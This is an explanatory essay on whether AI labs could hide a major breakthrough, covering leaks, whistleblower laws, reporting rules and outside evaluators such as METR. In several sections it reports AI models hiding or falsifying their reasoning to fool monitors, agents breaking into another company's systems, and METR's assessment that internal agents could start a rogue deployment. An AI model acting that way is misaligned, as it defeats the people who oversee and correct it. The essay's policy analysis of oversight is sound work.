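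Gossip mostly stays within the industry. Shlegeris and Anders say that some labs track rumours about their competitors well, and that friends at one company are often a good source of news about another. But Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI, while keeping its method for training reasoning models secret, wrongly assumed that the other labs already knew it. The researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Anyone who hears more has a reason not to publish it, because a friend could lose their job. Shlegeris also thinks gossip might stop during an intelligence explosion.

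### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, more than two dozen people told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, *AI employees sound alarm*, 2026). They said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and the models were improving quickly at mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. AI leaders have long forecast models that far surpass people in virtually every field, but these models did not yet do so.

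According to the sources, the models were difficult and perhaps impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could release these models safely, and some feared that executives would put profits first. People inside and outside the labs were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

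The article named two companies, so it was more specific than a forecast about AI in general. But it gave no test scores or dates for the hidden models, and no count of its sources at each lab. A reader could learn that both labs had something much stronger than their products, but not how much stronger, which lab was ahead or what exactly to prepare for.

Neither company denied the account in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even when that was costly. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security.

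Some of this was already public or soon would be. Anthropic had just presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an employee had found with an unreleased version of Claude, and the scores both labs published around that time showed that they had stronger models than any they sold. But the scores couldn't confirm the sources' more worrying claims, which were about control, so the public still depended mainly on anonymous sources for those.

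### Opinions and secrets

Lab employees can speak more freely about danger than they could a few years ago. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the San Francisco Public Press, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told a Senate hearing that anyone who refused would lose all their equity. He said the agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that they had done so. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he stood to lose nearly $2 million. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down once the press covered the dispute.

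In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked labs to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous way to report risks. They also asked labs not to punish anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks to the public after other routes had failed.

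By 2026, employees were stating their fears openly. In February, researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked the race to build ever more powerful models. Another researcher, Mikita Balesni, posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

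Within three weeks, OpenAI had fired both of them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. It said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

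In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. They also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak because nobody knew what was allowed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the three shared. But if OpenAI's account is accurate, staff could publicly call the company's work dangerous and still lose their jobs for passing on information without permission.

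An employee who posts that AI may kill everyone is giving a general warning. To give early warning of a specific model, the employee would have to disclose what it can do, which is the sort of information labs treat as confidential. So even many alarmed posts from lab employees don't show that the same people would reveal a hidden model.

Other disputes are just as hard to judge from outside. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer sued xAI in June, claiming it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok. An employee deciding whether to speak up can't easily tell what happened in such cases, and may decide not to risk it.

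### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law written for these employees. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI, a legal research group, found in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less computing than this threshold. A single model above it would bring the company under the law, but an employee might not know whether there was one.

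**Who is protected.** The law's broadest protection is for "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include thefts of model weights that cause harm, and deaths or injuries from a loss of control. LawAI points out that the definition could be read broadly to cover anyone who works on information security, or narrowly to cover only part of the safety team. An engineer who trains the model might not be covered. Contractors aren't covered, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

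A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53's rules for developers, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that comes from a catastrophic risk. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to prove it.

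Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) lists whom employees may tell: the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or any covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. LawAI warns that a lab could probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and that "federal authority" might not include a member of Congress. The law doesn't expressly protect an employee who tells the press or the public, even when danger is imminent.

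If the lab retaliates, the employee can sue. Once they show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also grant temporary relief, and must consider whether the lab's action would frighten other employees. A lawsuit is much more useful to the employee than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000, or about five seconds of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

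Employees who aren't covered still have some protection. California's older whistleblower law lets any employee report a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency.

Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in early September 2025, weeks before the governor signed the bill, limited the new protection to employees in safety roles. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. The San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, why he had accepted the amendments, and he said he couldn't recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against the companies, and that labs had a legitimate interest in protecting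 trade secrets.

The San Francisco Public Press found that SB 53 protects fewer workers, in narrower circumstances, than the federal laws for aviation, cars and railways. SB 53 covers dangers as well as injuries, so the Public Press seems too harsh in concluding that the law generally offers no protection before harm occurs. The bigger problem is that an employee has to judge whether a new kind of risk could hurt more than 50 people in one incident.

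### Is a breakthrough reportable?

Suppose a lab's new model can do a year of AI research in a month. An engineer thinks the public should know, but has seen no dangerous behaviour and no breach of the law. SB 53 probably doesn't protect the engineer, because faster research isn't on its list of catastrophic risks. The engineer could argue that the model will soon build a successor that evades control. That may well be true, but a court might not find a forecast specific enough.

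A model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself would fit the law better, because it would come closer to the category of autonomous cyberattacks. But LawAI notes that the law doesn't cover attacks that a person directs, however large. An employee who feared that executives would use the model against their enemies might not be legally protected in reporting that fear.

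The law can cover a breakthrough if deception is involved. A lab must tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives it to get around controls, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Any employee can report a lab that fails to do so. The false reasoning that Axios's sources described might qualify, depending on where it happened and how dangerous it was. Large developers also mustn't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or break their own published safety rules. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting that the lab had lied about a model, but not for reporting the model itself.

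Anthropic's staff gained another protected way to raise concerns when the company's shares began trading in November. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. It would help an employee who knew the company had told investors something false about its progress, but it wouldn't help much if the company had simply kept quiet.

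The public might not learn anything from a protected report, either. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley. The attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A summary published up to a year after a report can help people judge the law, but it would come too late to warn anyone about a model that a lab plans to replace within months.

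### Other states, Congress and Europe

New York and Illinois have broader tests for danger. New York's frontier AI law relies on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers contractors and both current and former employees. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of victims. Illinois's general law has protected employees who report such dangers since January 2025. Our engineer would have a better case in either state, but would still have to show a danger and report it to a manager or public body instead of a newspaper.

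| Law | Whom it protects | Danger without a breach of the law | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees with safety duties | Catastrophic risks only | Not expressly protected |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers | Not protected |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Substantial and specific dangers | Not protected |
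| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others | Generally not covered | Protected in some cases |

The European Union's directive is unusual in protecting some people who go public. Usually they are protected only if they first reported internally or to an authority and got no adequate response, but they can go public immediately if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects family members, and in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI. Since August 2026, the directive has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But protection generally requires a breach of EU law, so a surprising capability isn't enough. Someone working at a lab's office in California would also find the directive hard to use.

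The United States has no single federal whistleblower law for private companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors included. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Including national security matters for early warning because an employee could argue that a secret model able to shift the balance of power was such a danger, even if it had never misbehaved.

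None of these proposals was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. A month later, McDaniel found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it. Federal law could also weaken employees' existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on the draft's final wording, it could override SB 53's protections.

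### How many people can keep a secret?

The chance of a leak depends on how many people know, how likely each one is to talk and how long the secret has to last. If *n* people know, each leaks at a rate of *r* per month and the secret has to last *t* months, the expected number of leaks is *rnt*, and the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−rnt)

Suppose the rate is 0.1% a month, so one person in a thousand leaks in a typical month. If 1,000 people know for three months, *rnt* is 3 and the chance of a leak is 95%. With 200 people it is 45%, and with 30 people about 9%.

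The 0.1% is a guess, and the recent cases give only rough checks on it. If 24 of Axios's sources were employees, the two labs had 10,000 employees between them, and the sources talked over two months, the rate would be 0.12% a month. But some of the sources worked elsewhere, and a reporter was looking for people to interview. The sources also mostly described fears, which employees may share more readily than secrets.

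The case of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the rate is lower. Staff used the model for 30 days before the accidental leak, and no employee is known to have told the press in that time. If 2,000 employees knew about it and each had a 0.1% chance of telling the press that month, there was an 86% chance that at least one would. This is only one case, and Anthropic's staff may have seen little reason to expose a model that the company was preparing to announce. They might behave differently if they thought the company was hiding something dangerous.

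The physicist David Grimes published a similar model in 2016 to argue that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have come to light. He estimated the leak rate from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, flawed forensic evidence at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year. The guess of 0.1% a month is roughly 3,000 times higher. At Grimes's rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people would leak within three months is about 0.1%.

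Critics rightly objected that Grimes based his estimates only on secrets that had been exposed, which could make the leak rate look too high. His headcounts also included many employees who knew nothing, which could make it look too low. The Tuskegee researchers had published their findings in medical journals for decades, so that study was hardly secret. Some of his original curves showed the cumulative probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible, and he published a correction. The cases also differ from an AI lab, where staff have friends at rival companies and regularly get calls from reporters. His figure is therefore a poor estimate for labs, but it shows how much the answer depends on *r*.

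The formula also assumes that each person decides independently and that the rate never changes. Neither is likely, because employees of one lab share the same leaders, lawyers and fears. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff are loyal and never leak, or that they are unhappy and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking per month. The average rate is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people leaks within three months falls from 95% to 50%. Having many employees therefore does little to make a leak likely if they all keep quiet for the same reason.

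### Would AI workers keep the secret?

A lab whose models can do research could reduce the number of people who know about its progress. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI agents while everyone else worked on other projects. Governments have long used isolation, surveillance and interrogation to protect military secrets, but these measures make people miserable and less productive. A lab could apply them to AI workers with much smaller drawbacks. It can read everything an agent writes, keep it off the internet and erase its memory when it finishes a task, and the agent has no friends at rival labs to share secrets with.

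AI could also help the lab manage its remaining human staff. Models could read all internal messages for signs that someone was about to leak, and identify the employees most likely to object so that managers could keep them away from the project. Labs already divide information between teams, but this slows work when people can't find out what they need. An AI assistant with wider access could give each employee just enough information to do a task without revealing the project's purpose.

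By the formula, going from 1,000 people to 30 cuts the chance of a leak over three months from 95% to 9%. If those 30 were also half as likely to talk, the chance would fall to about 4%.

But to get the full benefit, the lab would have to keep most of its staff off the project before it had a breakthrough to hide. Suppose 1,000 people see the breakthrough, and after a month the lab moves all but 30 of them to other work. If the people who were moved learn nothing more and leak only during that first month, *rnt* is 1 + 0.06, and the chance of a leak over the three months is still 65%. They might also talk later about what they had seen, perhaps because the lab had suddenly removed them from its most important project.

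A company with thousands of employees can't easily reorganise itself that way. Managers would resist losing their teams, and many researchers joined because they wanted to work on the best models. Some would object on principle. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition about pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. If a lab started using AI to sort its staff by loyalty, it would give the disloyal ones a story that reporters could understand without technical knowledge.

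These objections make a very small circle less likely, but they don't rule it out. A lab's leaders could introduce the changes gradually and describe them as protection against spies, which might be partly true. Many employees would find it hard to object to better security, especially after a theft. An employee who had lost access to the newest models might also have nothing definite to report.

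More people would know than just the research team. Executives, security staff and the people who allocate chips would notice a project that used much of the lab's computing power, even if they didn't know what it had achieved. If 170 of them knew enough to leak, 200 people in total could do so, and the chance of a leak would be back to 45%.

The AI workers might not be reliable either. In safety tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email the authorities or the press about serious wrongdoing when it had been told to act boldly and had access to the right tools. Developers can train models not to do this, and a lab with a secret would have a strong reason to. But Axios's sources said that the most advanced models were already hard to control and sometimes hid their reasoning. A lab that used such models to do research and monitor staff would depend on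 them to keep its secret and to report employees who were about to leak it.

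## Would governments and outside evaluators find out, and could they say so?

Labs also tell some outsiders about unreleased models, either because a law requires it or because they have agreed to let someone look. Those outsiders usually learn much more than a reporter with an anonymous source, and people would be more likely to believe them. But they mostly learn it in confidence. How much early warning they can give depends on what the lab has to reveal, when it has to reveal it, and how much they may publish.

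### California's quarterly summaries

SB 53, the California law whose whistleblower clauses protect some lab employees, also makes labs report on models they haven't released. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a large frontier developer as a company above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

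This is probably the closest US law comes to requiring early warning, but the summaries cover the danger a model poses rather than what it can do. The lab writes both the assessment and the summary, so a lab whose model could do a year of AI research in a month might decide that its safeguards were good enough and send the state a short, reassuring document.

A summary filed every three months can also arrive after the lab has announced the model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after staff first used it. If a summary is due every 91 days and a model's first day of use is random, the chance that one is due within those 42 days is 42 ÷ 91, or about 46%. The public would therefore hear of a model like Mythos before the state did slightly more often than not. The summaries matter more for a model the lab never announces.

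Few officials would read the internal-use summaries. Labs submit them through a confidential portal, which the public can also use to report incidents (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the law doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may share. The anonymised annual reports that the state must produce from January 2027 don't have to cover the summaries either.

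In the bill's final amendments, lawmakers dropped the requirement that labs publish their internal-use assessments, according to the California Assembly analysis. The Legislature said that publishing such documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty for a violation from $10 million to $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

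The law requires labs to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and a transparency report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. But a model counts as deployed only when the lab makes it available to a third party other than outside testers, so a lab doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its staff use.

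### The break-in that no rule covered

SB 53 also requires labs to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

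Every incident on the law's list involves actual harm to people or property, except for some kinds of deception by a model. So if a model shows a startling new ability by breaking into another company's systems, its developer may not have to tell the state.

The public found out because OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these events triggered the law.

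State investigators got involved afterwards. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. In November he sued the company, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Investigators can get far more information through a subpoena than from a routine summary, and a lawsuit can make some of it public. But they need a reason to issue a subpoena, and in this case they got it from the news.

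In August, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California to make labs monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes an expert who thought that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the safeguards. The proposal would close only part of the gap, because it concerns conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It would not cover a model that became very good at AI research without breaking into anything.

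### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's approach. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, so they share many of the same gaps. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027 and give labs 72 hours to report a safety incident. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that in Illinois the 72 hours begin once a lab has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a lab can't gain time by waiting for certainty.

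Illinois also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York requires this. Neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. The lab must publish a version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls this version a high-level summary, while Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes it as a redacted copy.

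An annual audit would be good for catching a lab that routinely ignores its own safety rules, but the public could learn about a new model slowly, since a system that staff began using just after one audit might not appear in a published report for 13 months. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028.

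The federal government could also override the state laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns of challenges under an executive order and a White House policy framework. Even without a challenge, California may let labs meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, which need not require them to report to California. In that case, the federal government might be the only government to learn of an incident.

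The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and an earlier deadline. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will, which can be before training ends. The Commission keeps a public list of such models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers.

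Several leading labs signed a voluntary code in 2025 that commits them to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks by about the time they put it on the market. They also have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model's escape. Meta refused to sign the code.

But the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A lab that used a secret model only for research could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission. That argument would be harder to make if the model wrote the training data for a product on sale in Europe, though nobody has tested this.

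### Would a threshold of 10²⁶ operations catch the right model?

California's threshold works well for methods that use a lot of computing power. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that follows. If a lab pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ puts the model over the threshold.

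The threshold fails when better methods reduce the computing power a model needs. Suppose that reaching some dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ operations today, ten times the threshold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches 10²⁶ after:

log 10 ÷ log *g* years

That takes about 20 months at Amodei's guess of a fourfold annual improvement, or ten months at a 16-fold improvement, the low end of MIRI's estimate. After that, a lab could train an equally dangerous model without the law applying to it. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations suggests that this has already begun at the frontier.

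Under SB 53, one very large model makes a company a frontier developer, but the quarterly summaries and incident reports apply only to frontier models, which must themselves be above the threshold. A lab could therefore report on an unremarkable model above the threshold and say nothing about one below it that did most of the lab's research. An employee in a safety role could still report a danger from the smaller model, because the whistleblower clauses use a broader definition.

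Synthetic data creates another gap. California's definition mentions computing power that the developer applies to the model itself, but not computing power an older model used to generate the training data. A lab could use 10²⁶ operations to generate and check solutions, then train a small model on the best of them with far fewer operations. The preamble to the EU's law expressly counts synthetic data generation. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

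Critics of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had worried that a fixed threshold would miss smaller models made dangerous by more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 tries to address this by having the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. The Legislature would still have to act on those recommendations, and officials would still rely largely on each lab's own count of its operations.

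### Government testing and the White House accord

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute are government bodies that test frontier models. Both began as AI safety institutes. They test models with the labs' agreement, so a lab decides what to submit and when. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American body access to major new models before release.

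The two governments published their early joint reports too late to give the public advance notice. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the testers published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December, and the testers published their report 13 days later. Officials had learned about both models before the public did. They can share a worrying result within government much sooner than they publish it, as they may have done with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to government testers before announcing it. But testing that a lab arranges because a launch is coming could easily miss a model the lab never intends to launch.

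On 29 September 2026, leading companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Duball calls the arrangement self-regulatory. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors could be in place before the standards are.

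An auditor with access to a lab's internal models and computing records could learn about a breakthrough early, but one who only checked that the lab had the right committees and procedures might never hear of it. Auditors usually report to the company that hires them, and there is no sign yet that these auditors will have to tell the public anything. Newsom's office has criticised the federal government for leaving regulation to the companies. Newsom is a political opponent of the president, but the criticism is fair about early warning.

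The official channels compare as follows.

| Channel | What the lab must reveal | When | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses | Nothing |
| California, incidents | Mostly incidents that caused serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Anonymised annual totals |
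| New York, incidents | Similar to California | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Annual report from a state office |
| Illinois, audits | Access for an independent auditor | Every year, from January 2028 | Summary or redacted report |
| European Union | Existence of a model above 10²⁵ operations, if it is for the European market | Two weeks | List of models |
| US and British testing | Whatever the lab agrees to submit | Usually before a launch | Selected findings, often after the launch |
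| White House accord | Access for an outside auditor, on terms not yet clear | Auditor in place by 31 December 2026 | No known duty to publish |

Supporters of these laws intended them as a first step, not as a way to expose every secret model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way for the state to gather evidence for later laws by trusting labs to manage risks and then checking what they say. They also accept that California still needs fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that builds its own successors.

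### METR's look inside four labs

Some outside evaluators have seen more than any regulator is known to have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also provided unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

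The companies provided much of this information by answering a questionnaire. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which unpublished facts it could use, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final version. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

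The main question was whether agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against a company determined to find it and shut it down. It expected a highly robust one to become considerably more plausible within months.

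That was a useful general warning, and it named the companies involved but didn't identify which had the strongest model. METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR needs good relationships with the labs to do its work, and says this affected some of its judgments.

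Any company could also have withdrawn without explanation before it approved the use of its information. Readers of the report know that four companies finished, but they wouldn't have known if a fifth had left because the findings were alarming. The right to leave silently may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it is a serious weakness for early warning because a company with something to hide has the most reason to use it.

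METR would still say publicly if it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, though it couldn't reveal what the company had removed. In this report, it said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the text. If METR left this assurance out of a future report, readers would know that something significant was missing, and the company could prevent that only by withdrawing.

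The process was also slow. METR published on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed. Later in the year, METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 64 days. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview eight days into the window. If METR saw it, its researchers knew about the model weeks before the leak on 26 March and kept it secret, as they had agreed.

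A METR researcher described this experience in the blog Planned Obsolescence. Every question had to have an obvious connection to the risk of misbehaving AI, so METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss everything the companies had sent. When the researchers could finally talk to more of their peers, they discovered considerations they had missed.

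A questionnaire of this kind is a poor way to find a breakthrough that nobody expects. The researcher's friend compared it to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. If an evaluator asked about the most capable internal model and the lab answered honestly, it would learn of a secret model, but perhaps not of a new training method that was about to produce a much stronger model.

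The study did avoid one of the main problems with government testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of a single model at its release. A lab can't avoid an assessment held every few months by keeping a model in-house.

### Assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators more continuous access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other evaluators, each working within an agreed scope.

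Working inside a lab solves some of the questionnaire's problems. An assessor with an employee's access may find something they didn't know to ask about, and can notice it within days instead of waiting for the next study. Anthropic's arrangement looks better for finding surprises, because six people with broad access can follow a lead across projects. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations with different skills, but a team studying one subject might not be allowed to look at an unrelated project.

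The companies also set different limits on publishing. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An unannounced model's abilities are among the most confidential information a lab has, so either company could try to remove the details that would give the public a specific warning.

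The public learned from METR's October assessment that Anthropic's progress had sped up, despite the redactions, so similar conclusions might survive redaction in future. If an assessor can always publish its conclusion, the public could get a credible warning about a named lab without learning how its models work. During an intelligence explosion, a delay would do more damage than a redaction, because a two-month-old conclusion could describe a model the lab had already replaced several times.

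Anthropic compared its METR assessors to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. A bank can't end an examiner's access, because the law grants it, whereas METR is there by agreement. American bank examiners' findings are also generally confidential, and the public often learns of a bank's problems only when the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. Examiners are useful because their agency can order the bank to change, but METR has no such power over Anthropic, so its influence comes mainly from publishing.

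Assessors also depend on what staff are willing to tell them. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI disputes this, but his claim could make other employees more careful about what they say to an assessor.

### Would the White House help keep the secret?

Most of this assumes that officials who learned of a breakthrough would want to warn the public if they could. In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo predicts that part of the US government would help the lab keep it secret. He argues that even lab leaders who wanted to use AGI to seize power would have reason to tell the president. If they didn't tell him and an employee then went to the White House, he might be alarmed and shut the project down. If they had already told him the technology was dangerous and asked him to help keep it from China, he would probably see the employee as a traitor.

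The lab's choice can be written as a comparison of risks. Let *p* be the chance that somebody tells the White House about a hidden project, *q* the chance that the White House then stops it, and *s* the chance that the White House stops or takes over the project after hearing about it from the lab. Confiding is the safer choice for the lab when:

*s* < *p* × *q*

Suppose *p* is 30% and *q* is 50%. The lab should then confide if it thinks there is less than a 15% chance that the president will react badly. If it has kept the project to a few loyal people and *p* is only 5%, that threshold falls to 2.5%. Kokotajlo's argument is weakest for a lab that is very good at keeping secrets, but such a lab might still want the government's help with security or protection from other countries.

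In return, Kokotajlo expects the White House to help prevent leaks and to suppress or discredit any that occurred. He thinks no other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval. Officials might also avoid consulting outside experts, because each new person could leak. The lab's leaders and a few officials would then have to judge whether the system was safe, though most of them couldn't assess it themselves.

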